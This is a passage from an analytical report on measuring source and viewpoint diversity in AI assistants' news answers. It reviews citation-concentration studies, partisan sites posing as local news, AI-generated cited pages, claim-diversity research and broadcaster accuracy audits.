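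Even if people do no better, assessors still have a problem, because software can produce far more versions than an editor can read. The EU's AI Act lets publishers leave AI-generated text on matters of public interest unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. An editor may read the original carefully and never see the versions. In one of the German articles, about converting empty buildings into affordable housing, DeepSeek's version for young readers left out the sentence saying that safety requirements would still apply, but its version for language learners kept this point. If the editor had marked that sentence as essential before the software wrote the versions, a simple check could have stopped the one for young readers from being published.

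## Judging which sources AI assistants cite

An AI assistant that answers a question about the rent cap usually links to some of the web pages it used. An outside assessor can record these citations and score them for source diversity, as she would score the outlets in a town. Citations are only partial evidence of where an answer came from, because an assistant may use a page without citing it, or cite one that doesn't support what it wrote. But they do determine which publishers a reader can click through to.

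### Questions, citations and baselines

An assessor's results depend heavily on the questions asked. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used questions that people had typed into Search Arena, a website that shows users answers from two AI search systems and asks which they prefer. Only 9 per cent of the 366,087 citations in the answers led to news outlets, and most of the questions were not about politics. Real questions show how people use assistants, but an assessor needs a great many of them to learn much about news.

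She can write her own questions instead, but her wording can steer the search. "What does the rent cap mean for landlords?" will tend to bring up landlords' associations, and "Will the rent cap protect me from eviction?" will tend to bring up tenants' groups. Her model of democracy can guide her choice of questions. A liberal assessor might ask what a voter would want to know in the week before the vote, and a participatory one might ask how to give evidence to the parliamentary committee. She should settle the list before she sees any answers.

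Anyone judging which sources AI assistants cite has to ask questions the way readers do. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) used software to enter 712 questions into the public websites of four assistants, because the versions developers reach through a programming interface can give different answers. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists timing, subscription tier, location and language among the things that change a chatbot's response. It is therefore better to repeat each question over several days and publish the settings than to rely on a single run.

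The next step is to group the cited pages by outlet and then by owner, because different outlets can have the same owner, as CBS News and CNN have since October 2026. The last step is to compare the result with a baseline. If an assistant's citations have an HHI of 0.25, the assistant may have narrowed the news, or the news may already have been that concentrated. Web traffic is a common baseline because it shows what people read. Search engine results for the same question are a better baseline for measuring what changes when people switch from searching to asking an assistant.

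### Citations in 77 countries

Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared seven AI systems' citations of news sites with the sites' traffic. They identified the owners of 9,761 news sites from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, and took estimates of each site's visitors from the analytics company SimilarWeb. They calculated an HHI of traffic, on a scale of 0 to 10,000, for the 77 countries in which they could identify at least five owners, counting all the outlets a state controls as having one owner.

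The number of owners was a poor guide to concentration. Britain had 215 identified owners and a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 1,877, because the BBC alone had 40 per cent of the traffic. Türkiye had only 26 owners but a lower HHI, 1,360. Grouping outlets by owner raised a country's HHI by a median factor of 1.30, and seems to capture owners' real influence. In an international survey, journalists reported more pressure from owners in countries where the largest owner had a bigger share of traffic. When Carragher and Carley scored outlets without grouping them, the link was too weak to be significant.

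Wikipedia is an uneven source for who owns news sites. The owner it listed matched the one in an independent directory of American newspapers for 73.5 per cent of the sites on both lists, although the matching sites had 91.9 per cent of the traffic. Many of the mismatches arose because Wikipedia's editors had not yet recorded recent sales. In Britain the data covered 54 per cent of the corporate titles in another directory and only 9 per cent of the independent ones, so the study largely leaves out small independent publishers.

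Carragher and Carley took most of their citation data from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-optimization tools. Ahrefs records which sites five AI systems cite when answering questions people often ask Google. For each country, Carragher and Carley divided the HHI of a system's citations by the HHI of traffic to the same outlets. A ratio above 1 means the system's citations were more concentrated than the traffic.

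| System | Ratio by outlet (median country) | Countries with a ratio above 1 | Ratio by owner (median country) | Countries with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 65 of 76 | 1.79 | 47 of 53 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 59 of 76 | 1.33 | 42 of 54 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 60 of 76 | 1.34 | 39 of 54 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 61 of 76 | 1.33 | 41 of 54 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 51 of 76 | 1.11 | 35 of 54 |

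Gemini's ratio of 2.08 means that in the median country, its citations were spread over about half as many effective outlets as traffic was. The ratios are lower by owner because traffic is already more concentrated once outlets are grouped by owner. In points, though, the average increase was larger by owner (600) than by outlet (445). In Search Arena data, which covered only 13 to 31 countries, citations from Perplexity and an older OpenAI model were also more concentrated than traffic.

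The outlet that the assistants cited most was also the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries, so they were not simply favouring the outlets that people already visit most. An assistant's citations can therefore be more concentrated than the market and still send readers to outlets they wouldn't have chosen, which an HHI doesn't measure.

The citation data are weakest on ownership. Only 1,653 of the 4,584 news sites the assistants cited had a known owner, so the owner columns cover just the better-documented sites.

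### Why some concentration is unavoidable

Citations can become concentrated simply because each answer cites only a few pages. For example, suppose a country has ten news sites, where the largest has 19 per cent of the traffic and the other nine have 9 per cent each. The HHI of traffic is 0.109. An assistant cites three sites in every answer. The largest site is always one of them because it covers every story, and the other nine share the remaining two places equally. The largest site therefore gets a third of the citations and the others get 7.4 per cent each, which gives an HHI of 0.160. The ratio of citation HHI to traffic HHI is 1.47, higher than ChatGPT's, although the assistant only picked three relevant pages for each answer.

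The effect can also go the other way. If an assistant never cites a site twice in one answer, the BBC can't get more than a third of the citations in a three-source answer, which is less than its share of British traffic. So a ratio near 1 isn't proof that an assistant has no preferences, either. Carragher and Carley acknowledged that some of the increase may be unavoidable. They also left out the order of the citations, although a reader is more likely to notice the first than the ninth.

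An assessor can account for the short length of citation lists by using a baseline of the same length. She could record the first eight links a search engine returns for each question and compare them with an assistant's eight citations. If both are equally concentrated, the narrowing comes from short lists and not from anything peculiar to AI.

Carragher and Carley also reported that the ratio was higher in countries where ownership was less concentrated, and suggested that AI systems may concentrate those markets most. The correlation was a modest −0.32, and errors in the traffic estimates could explain part of it because traffic concentration is the ratio's denominator. If a country's traffic concentration is underestimated, its ownership will look more dispersed than it is and the increase in concentration will look larger.

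### AI Overviews and the Paramount merger

On 6 October 2026 Paramount Skydance, which owns CBS News, bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which owned CNN, for more than $110 billion. By Carragher and Carley's index, the merger raised the concentration of American online news traffic by 9.9 per cent. They compared this with a scenario in which all the traffic that now comes from ordinary search results passes through AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results, and goes to sites in proportion to their citations in the summaries. In that scenario, concentration would rise by 33.3 per cent in the United States and 26.3 per cent in the median country.

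The comparison is between an actual merger and a hypothetical extreme in which all search traffic follows the summaries' citations. A smaller shift in traffic would have a smaller effect. Because the HHI squares each share, a mixture of two traffic patterns never scores higher than the weighted average of their scores. If half of search traffic followed the summaries' citations, concentration would therefore rise by at most half of 33.3 per cent, or about 17 per cent. At least 30 per cent of search traffic would have to follow them to match the merger's effect (9.9 ÷ 33.3).

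It is also doubtful that traffic follows citations at all. Carragher and Carley cite an estimate that people click on only about one AI citation in twenty, a much lower rate than for ordinary search results, so much of the traffic may disappear instead of moving to the cited sites. The scenario is then better understood as an estimate of whose names readers see. The effect on publishers' income could be worse than the HHI shows, because the index measures shares and doesn't change if every outlet loses half its visitors. Carragher and Carley treat their findings about AI as hypotheses for studies that follow the same outlets over time.

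They concluded that AI policy may now matter more than merger review, which targets owners within one country. Their figures do not prove this, but including Google would strengthen the comparison. The merger gives one company control of two newsrooms, while the scenario redistributes attention among publishers and leaves Google out. An assessor who follows Baker would add Google to the list of owners.

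### State-controlled outlets

Carragher and Carley found no preference for state-controlled media in the Ahrefs data, which come mostly from English questions. But in the Search Arena data, when people asked in their own country's language and the answer cited that country's outlets, state-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic.

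The ratio is high because the commercial outlets received only 0.61 times the citations that their traffic predicted. The state-controlled outlets received 1.01 times the predicted number, so their share of citations almost exactly matched their share of the audience. Assistants tend to cite large outlets less often than their traffic would suggest, but they did not do this with the state-controlled ones. Under a reflective benchmark based on audiences, the commercial outlets had too little space and the state-controlled ones had about the right amount.

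The figure also mainly reflects two of the sixteen countries, Russia and China, which supplied 391 of the 426 citations to state outlets in the ten countries with the most data. State outlets got 1.37 times as many citations as predicted in China but 0.78 times as many in Russia. A separate test that gave every country equal weight found no significant difference from what traffic would predict.

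The effect of language is better supported. State-controlled outlets received 16.7 per cent of the citations to these countries' outlets when people asked in the national language and 6.0 per cent when they asked in English. Answers to Russian questions contained 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as answers to English ones, and answers to Mandarin questions contained 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media. But people who write in Russian may also ask about different topics. An assessor could separate the effect of language from that of topic by asking the same questions in both languages.

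Audits without a baseline are harder to interpret. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of four chatbots on 3,136 news questions. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the chatbots cited state-controlled sources, such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT, in 35 per cent of their answers about foreign policy. That figure doesn't separate answers that relied on these sources for facts from answers that cited them as evidence of a government's position. An answer about Beijing's position on Taiwan, for example, might reasonably cite the *Global Times* to show that position.

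In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard to compare AI answers with traditional search results. For the most part, the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search results linked to them.

### Narrow assistants and a varied supply

AI assistants differ a great deal in the sources they cite, which matters for external diversity. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five AI models the same simple question about each of the 35 US Senate races on each of the 18 days before the November 2026 midterm elections. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five for each model, race and day. When two models answered the same question on the same day, most pairs shared less than 10 per cent of their sources.

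The models also used different kinds of source. About a quarter of the pages GPT cited were on government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were on the candidates' campaign sites. More than half of Claude's citations were to news, and it almost never cited campaign or government sites. Claude searched for polls in 30 per cent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 per cent. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that combines opinion polls.

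Under the competitive version of the liberal model, this result is mixed for both GPT and Claude. GPT's citations let a voter compare programmes in the candidates' own words, but campaign sites don't examine their own candidate's record. Claude's citations lead to more journalism, but much of it may be about who is ahead.

Each model relied most on a different outlet for news: the AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. Internal diversity can therefore be low while external diversity is high. Suppose each of four assistants gives 70 per cent of its news citations to its main outlet and 10 per cent to each of the other three assistants' main outlets. Within any one assistant the HHI is 0.52, so the effective number of outlets is 1.9. If the same number of people use each assistant, every outlet gets a quarter of all citations, and the effective number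 across the four is 4.

That result depends on how many people use each assistant. If 85 per cent of people use the first assistant and 5 per cent use each of the others, the first assistant's most-cited source gets 61 per cent of the citations that people see, and the effective number falls to 2.4. An assessor who pools citations without weighting them by use will therefore overstate diversity. Even weighted pooling can hide how narrow each assistant's sources are, which is why Carragher and Carley scored each system separately and then averaged the scores. Few readers put the same question to four assistants, so the figure of 1.9 is more relevant to most of them.

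The 10 per cent overlap may overstate how much the models differ. Assistants vary from one answer to the next, so an assessor should also ask one model the same question twice and measure how many sources the two answers share. If that figure were only 20 per cent, much of the difference between models would be due to chance. Yahoo also republishes other organisations' reports, so if GPT cited an AP story on the agency's own site and Claude cited the same story on Yahoo, the two would count as different sources. Tracing reports to their origin would give a better estimate.

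Carragher and Carley's findings seem at first to contradict the Senate study. They ranked outlets by how often each system cited them, and the median correlation between pairs of systems was 0.65. Each system's ranking had a correlation of about 0.51 with traffic, so if traffic were all the systems had in common, their rankings would have correlated at about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51). Carragher and Carley took the gap as a sign that the systems agree for reasons other than popularity.

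Both findings can be true, because two assistants may cite Reuters often and a village newspaper rarely across thousands of questions and still choose different pages for any one question. The 0.26 benchmark is also too low, because SimilarWeb's traffic figures are estimates, and errors in them weaken the measured link between each system and traffic but not the link between the two systems.

### Concentration in the 2025 data

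Yang had found similar differences between companies in the Search Arena data from March to May 2025. Yang measured how similar two models' news citations were, on a scale where 1 means the same outlets in the same proportions. Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58.

| Company | News outlets cited | Share of news citations to the top 20 (%) | Gini coefficient | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) |
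|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | 67.3 | 0.83 | 14.5 | 0.3 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 28.5 | 0.77 | 23.6 | 1.2 |
| Google | 881 | 31.9 | 0.69 | 26.3 | 0.8 |

OpenAI's models clearly had the most concentrated news citations, with 22.8 per cent going to Reuters and 12.2 per cent to the AP. Whether Google's or Perplexity's models came next depends on the measure. Perplexity's cited far more outlets than Google's and relied less on their top 20, but they had a higher Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when all outlets have equal shares, to 1, when one outlet has everything.

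The Gini coefficient can make an assistant's sources look less diverse when it cites more outlets. An assistant that splits its citations equally between two newspapers has a Gini of 0. Another that gives 18 per cent to each of five newspapers and 1 per cent to each of ten small ones has a Gini of 0.57, although its effective number of outlets is 6.1 and the first assistant's is 2. The second assistant's Gini is higher because the small newspapers get fewer citations than the large ones, even though they give readers more sources. The effective number is therefore a safer measure of source diversity.

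Yang described the low share of right-leaning outlets as a pronounced liberal bias. The political scores come from a study of which websites registered Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter. That method is reasonable for American outlets, but Search Arena had users all over the world. Spain's *El País* and the Russian business site RBC both count as left-leaning, which reflects the politics of the Americans who share them more than the outlets' own.

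Most citations went to outlets that the scores place in the centre, such as Reuters, so the finding also depends on where the boundaries of the centre are drawn. But the right's share was about 1 per cent or less, and moving the boundary a little would hardly bring it up to a benchmark based on American votes. Under a benchmark that admits only outlets with a record of accuracy, whether that share is too small would depend on how many right-leaning outlets qualify, and Yang didn't compare the citations with such a list. Of the citations to outlets with a quality rating, 89.7 to 96.2 per cent, depending on the company, went to outlets rated as high-quality.

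Users are unlikely to correct any of this by switching assistants. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, people tended to prefer the longer answer, and neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets had a significant effect on their preference.

### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

High external diversity is worth less if some of the sources are disguised campaign material. NewsGuard's analysts tested seven chatbots with election questions linked to six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that look like local newspapers, and published the results in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 per cent of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7 per cent of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named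 in the text.

Readers can tell little from the names about who runs these outlets. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to the Republican-aligned group One Nation. The *Juneau Independent*, a local newspaper with no connection to either, had to explain who was behind them. An assessor who counted outlets by name would record three Alaskan news sources, but one who looked up the owners would record one newspaper and two political organisations.

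The overall rate is probably higher than what voters encounter, because the analysts chose questions that the partisan sites were likely to have covered. The figures for each chatbot are also less precise than they look, because each is based on 24 answers. They range from 70.8 per cent for ChatGPT to 29.2 per cent for Grok, and the gap between Claude (50 per cent) and Gemini (41.7 per cent) is only two answers.

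ChatGPT's high rate may partly reflect how many pages it cites. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 pages per answer and Gemini cited 7.3. If every citation had an 8 per cent chance of leading to a partisan site, 71 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 45 per cent of Gemini's would contain at least one such citation. Those figures are close to NewsGuard's, although the two audits used different questions. An assessor should therefore report the share of citations that lead to partisan sites as well as the share of answers that contain one, to avoid penalising an assistant for citing more sources.

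Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If they published three times as many articles, an assistant with no political preference would cite them about three times as often. Readers still get more left-leaning sources, but the cause may be how much each side published. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it benefits if people worry about unlabelled sources.

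A second investigation, NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), found the same problem in a real campaign. When asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. It is one of ten such sites, each promoting a single Democrat, in a group of 37 that a digital security firm linked together.

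ChatGPT cited the ten sites in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). As Huo noted, Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so an assistant can filter out such sites.

NPR couldn't find out who runs the network, so an assessor can't be sure how to group citations to the ten sites. Counting them separately gives ten sources, but they are one source if a single organisation runs them all. She can calculate the score both ways and publish both results. She can't rely on large ownership datasets to settle the matter. Carragher and Carley's covers only sites whose owners appear on Wikipedia or Wikidata, and a site launched a few months before an election is unlikely to be there.

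### Pages that software wrote

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested whether assistants cite pages that other AI systems wrote. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and the answers cited 26,266 different pages. They could extract text from 19,154 of these and ran it through Pangram, the detector that Russell and colleagues used on newspapers. Pangram classified about 16 per cent as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 per cent for Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT.

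The true share of AI-generated pages is probably higher than the 16 per cent that Pangram detected. Allaham and Diakopoulos gave Pangram 105 articles from websites that a published report had identified as AI-generated, and it detected 72 of them. If it missed pages at the same rate in the main audit, about 23 per cent of the cited pages were AI-generated (0.16 ÷ 0.686). That assumes software wrote all 105 articles, which they couldn't confirm. They also couldn't check the 27 per cent of pages from which they extracted no text, such as PDFs.

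Their results show that a source diversity score can favour the assistant that cites the most AI-generated pages. Copilot's citations were the most evenly spread of the four, with a Gini coefficient of 0.49, and it cited the largest share of AI-generated pages. ChatGPT's were the most concentrated, at 0.65, and it cited the smallest share. The 25 most-cited websites, which included Wikipedia and many government sites, received 23.8 per cent of all citations but accounted for only 2.9 per cent of the AI-generated pages. Nearly all the other AI-generated pages came from websites that an assistant cites once or twice, which also make its list of sources look varied.

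Some AI-generated pages may contain facts that no other page has. But when an assistant summarises pages that other software compiled from the web, the reader is further from the original reporting, and the citation doesn't show this.

An AI-written site can also become one of the most-cited sources. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) described the Ballot Brief, which Ben Torres Ezrick built by sending AI agents across the web to collect information on thousands of candidates. He wanted both people and chatbots to use it. In tests by the *Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited it in 22 per cent of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75 per cent. Werdmuller (2026) noted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* that Claude at first used voter guides from nonprofit organisations, but frequently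 linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests.

This looks inconsistent with the Senate study, in which most pairs of models had few sources in common, but the difference may lie in the questions. Journalists write a lot about Senate races, so models have many pages to draw on, while a county race may have only a few pages about it anywhere. Several assistants can then rely on a single site that covers every candidate, which reduces external diversity where voters have the fewest alternatives. An assessor should therefore score well-covered and thinly covered subjects separately.

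Errors on such a site can spread in the same way. *华盛顿邮报：一个几乎没人访问的网站，如何成为AI的信息来源？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on the *Post*'s investigation, describes how Copilot repeated the Ballot Brief's false claim that Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, had supported a bill that passed before he took office. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) examined more than 3,000 chatbot-written guides for addresses across the United States and often traced errors to cited websites that also appeared to be AI-made. An assessor who only counts citations would have recorded the Ballot Brief as one more independent publisher. She can avoid this by opening the twenty or so sites that each assistant cites most and checking who compiled the pages and from what sources.

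## Judging the range and accuracy of AI answers

An assistant can cite twenty publishers for the same point, so an assessor judging how varied its answers are has to look at the claims as well as the links. She also has to check whether the claims are true, because invented claims, like invented speakers, make the answers look more varied than they are.

### Splitting answers into claims

An assistant's answers vary, so researchers ask it a question many times, in the wordings that real users choose, and pool the answers. They split the answers into claims, which are single statements such as "the cap starts in January". They then group claims with the same meaning and calculate an effective number from the sizes of the groups.

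Suppose ten AI answers about a rent cap contain 20 claims. Ten of the claims are that the cap will reduce the number of flats to let, six that it will protect tenants from sudden increases, two that landlords will spend less on repairs, and two that the cap starts in January. The shares are 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent, and the effective number of distinct claims, calculated from entropy, is 3.2. If the cap actually starts in March, the claim about January is an error. Without it the effective number is 2.6, so the error made the answers look more varied.

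Grouping the claims is the hardest step, because software that compares wording can put opposite claims together. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) report that a common similarity measure gave a score of 0.94, where 1 means identical, to a statement that Claude Shannon was the father of information theory and a statement that he was not. They therefore grouped two claims only if each implied the other. For example, "The cap limits increases to 2 per cent" implies that the cap limits increases, but the reverse isn't true, so these would count as two claims. This strict rule raises the number of groups for every system.

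Wright and colleagues also allowed for sample size, since a varied system needs a larger sample before its rarer claims appear. They estimated how much of each system's range a sample had captured, mainly from the number of claims that appeared only once. If 30 of 100 claims appeared once, roughly 30 per cent of further claims would be new, so the sample would cover about 70 per cent of the system's range. They then trimmed the samples to the same coverage before comparing them.

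### Twenty-seven systems and a web search

The study covered 27 systems released between late 2022 and August 2025, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and from OpenAI. Wright and colleagues chose 155 topics. Thirty were general, such as nuclear weapons and democracy, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries, such as the Berlin Wall and the Falklands War. They put each topic into 200 requests modeled on those of real users, such as a request for an essay. Each system answered every request twice, once from memory alone and once with relevant paragraphs from web pages, a technique called retrieval. The researchers split the resulting 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. As a baseline, they split up to 40 Google results for each topic into claims in the same way.

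| Source of the claims | Average effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Typical system, from memory | 940 |
| Typical system, with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied system | 2,621 |
| Google results | 3,110 |

Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Retrieval increased the typical system's range by about 70 per cent, but no system matched the range of the search results.

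The trend depends on counting claims. Wright and colleagues also measured the average similarity between whole answers, as earlier research had done. On the same data, this measure showed little change over time and no difference from retrieval, because two long answers on one topic get a high similarity score even when they make different claims.

Larger models had a narrower range than smaller ones from the same period. Wright and colleagues suggested that large models memorise more and so return to the same standard material. But smaller models tend to make more mistakes, and nobody checked whether the claims were true, so errors may explain some of the smaller models' extra variety.

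The gain from retrieval may also be smaller in everyday use. Wright and colleagues shuffled the relevant paragraphs so that a system saw different material for different requests. Commercial assistants, whose citations tend to be more concentrated than web traffic, may show many users the same few pages. The benefit was greater for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for those from the other countries, and it rose with the variety of the search results for a country's topics (a correlation of 0.73). Since the researchers searched from the United States, their search results may have under-represented what other countries publish about themselves.

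Wright and colleagues matched claims about eight countries other than the United States with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language to find out whose knowledge the answers contained. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and didn't reflect the local ones more for any. This matters for culture, one of McQuail's criteria, because it concerns whose account of a country's past people learn. But the requests were in English, so the result doesn't show what a Brazilian would learn by asking in Portuguese.

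More local-language material won't always make answers better, because where a government controls the press, much of that material is the government's own account. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found that chatbots passed on content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). An assessor applying McQuail's criterion of freedom should therefore check which local sources the extra claims come from, not just how many there are.

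### Is a web search a fair baseline?

The search results were 18.7 per cent more varied than GPT-5's answers, so the answers were 15.7 per cent less varied than the search results. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly reversed this comparison, describing GPT-5 as at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google.

A larger problem is that nobody reads 40 pages about a topic or asks about it in 200 ways. Wright and colleagues meant the comparison to describe what people see in aggregate, but searchers don't read all the results equally often. Suppose each of 40 pages makes one claim that appears on no other. If equal numbers of people read each page, the effective number of claims is 40. If 60 per cent read only the first page, 20 per cent read only the second, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 38, it falls to about 5.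 Weighting the results by real clicks would shrink Google's lead and might eliminate it.

Other features of the study make the lead look too small. The researchers searched only for the name of each topic, and their sample of web pages captured less of the full range than their samples of answers did, so they described 18.7 per cent as a minimum. Links in assistants' answers could widen what a reader learns, but Reeves (2026) noted in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click them.

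Pooled answers, like pooled citations, can also hide how little each person sees, so an assessor should score individual answers as well as the pool. For one reader, the fairest comparison is between one answer and the two or three search results she would otherwise have read, cut to a similar length.

The study is more useful for comparing kinds of system than for judging the assistants people use in late 2026. Its newest model dates from August 2025, and if the upward trend continued, later ones may have closed the gap. All the events it used also happened before the oldest model's training data ended, so it didn't test how assistants handle current news.

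### Correct answers that are always the same

Assistants can also be accurate but narrow. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured what share of all valid answers a system gives, so invented answers don't count. They asked ten models to write about well-known members of various professions and compared the names with lists on Wikipedia. For physicists, models named about 6 per cent of the people on the list, most often Einstein. Together, the ten models named between 2 and 24 per cent of the people listed, depending on the profession. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a result with at least 200 known proofs, models repeatedly gave Euclid's.

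The models could supply much of the missing range when asked. Across ten separate answers, a model gave on average between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. It gave many more when the researchers asked for alternatives in follow-up questions. Asking for several people at once also raised the number, but by less, and increasing the randomness of the models' output helped little. Some models began to give wrong names when pressed for more, and 71 per cent of those from Qwen 2.5 were invalid.

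The same method would work for news if the assessor had a list of valid answers. For the rent cap, she could use the arguments submitted to the parliamentary committee. Suppose there are 12, and the assistant gives the same three every time. It then covers a quarter of them by default. If it gives nine, including those three, when a user asks for all the arguments, the other six were available but most people would never see them. She could then criticize the default answer without claiming that the system lacks the information.

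Kirsten and colleagues didn't recommend the widest possible range in every case. Someone who wants to know what the cap is needs the standard explanation. A narrow range becomes a problem when people are exploring a question, or when millions of them receive the same few examples.

### Knowledge collapse

Some researchers fear "knowledge collapse," in which AI answers gradually reduce what people know to a narrow and perhaps inaccurate set of ideas. This could happen because people stop encountering less common facts and arguments. It could also happen through training, because models learn from text on the web. As more of that text comes from earlier models, each generation may lose some of the information in the previous one.

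Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several models slows knowledge collapse. They made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and divided the same total amount of Wikipedia text among them for training. Each copy then wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the copies as training material for the next round, and continued for ten rounds. After each round, they measured how well the copies predicted Wikipedia text they had not been trained on.

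The single model did best only in the first two or three rounds, when it benefited from being trained on all the text. Over all ten rounds, four copies had the best average score. Sixteen copies started badly because each was trained on so little text, but they improved in later rounds. Hodel and West explain that models trained on different material can correct each other's errors, while a single model cannot recover a fact it has lost. Using several models helped more when the models were larger, and it still helped when a tenth of the training material in each round was original text.

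These models were tiny by commercial standards, and the test measured how closely they matched Wikipedia, not the range of viewpoints they could offer. The copies also learned from separate parts of the data, while companies train their models on much of the same web. Three assistants from three companies may therefore protect less against collapse than three of Hodel and West's copies.

Kirsten and colleagues found that different models favoured different valid answers, so people who use several assistants will see more of them in total. But even ten models left out at least three-quarters of each list, so using more assistants won't recover facts that all of them omit.

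Wright and colleagues found that newer models give a wider range of answers, and presented this as evidence against the more pessimistic forecasts. Their results cover only about three years, and they warned that retrieval would lose its benefit if AI-generated pages came to dominate the web. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that assistants already cite some AI-generated pages, so an assessor should watch for such citations.

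### Accuracy, sourcing and context

Accuracy is part of objectivity, another of McQuail's criteria, and needs a separate test. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, editorial comment added by the assistant, and context.

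The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Problems with sourcing were the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and context at 14 per cent. Several answers still named Francis as pope, weeks after his death and the election of his successor. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12 per cent had a significant problem with it, such as words the speaker never said.

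Gemini accounts for much of the total. Journalists reported significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other three assistants, mainly because it often credited a broadcaster without linking to any of the broadcaster's reports. The journalists may have encouraged this by beginning their questions with an instruction to use their own broadcaster's sources where possible. Few ordinary users do that, so the sourcing figure is a poor estimate of what they encounter. The accuracy figures are probably more representative, and they were similar for all four assistants, with significant problems in 18 to 22 per cent of answers.

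The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, which allows a rough comparison.

| Significant problem | BBC, December 2024 (%) | BBC, May–June 2025 (%) | All broadcasters, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 51 | 37 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 31 | 25 | 20 |
| Context | 22 | 13 | 14 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12 | 3 | 6 |

The overall improvement is too large to be due to chance, but the change in accuracy could be, since the BBC rated only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. Most of the assistants in the first round were paid versions, so the free versions may have improved by more than the table shows.

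The rate of significant problems ranged from 26 per cent at one broadcaster to 67 per cent at another. Assistants may work better in some languages, and some journalists may have rated more strictly. The raters also had a stake in the results, because public broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences and want more control over how assistants use their work. Without ratings of journalists' own summaries on the same scale, nobody can tell how much worse the assistants were than a newsroom.

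Some of the problems with context and opinion also reduce the range of viewpoints. Czech Radio's evaluator found that Copilot had drawn on a debate between two opponents and reported only one side. In an answer about how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had disputed it. A coder who counted viewpoints would find only one in each answer, but the Czech answer might still pass an accuracy check, since everything in it could be true.

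The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that it was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims online, both before and after it had published corrections. The title of the first report from its new benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, points to another difficulty for assessors, because an accuracy score may be out of date within a week.

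### When more viewpoints make an answer worse

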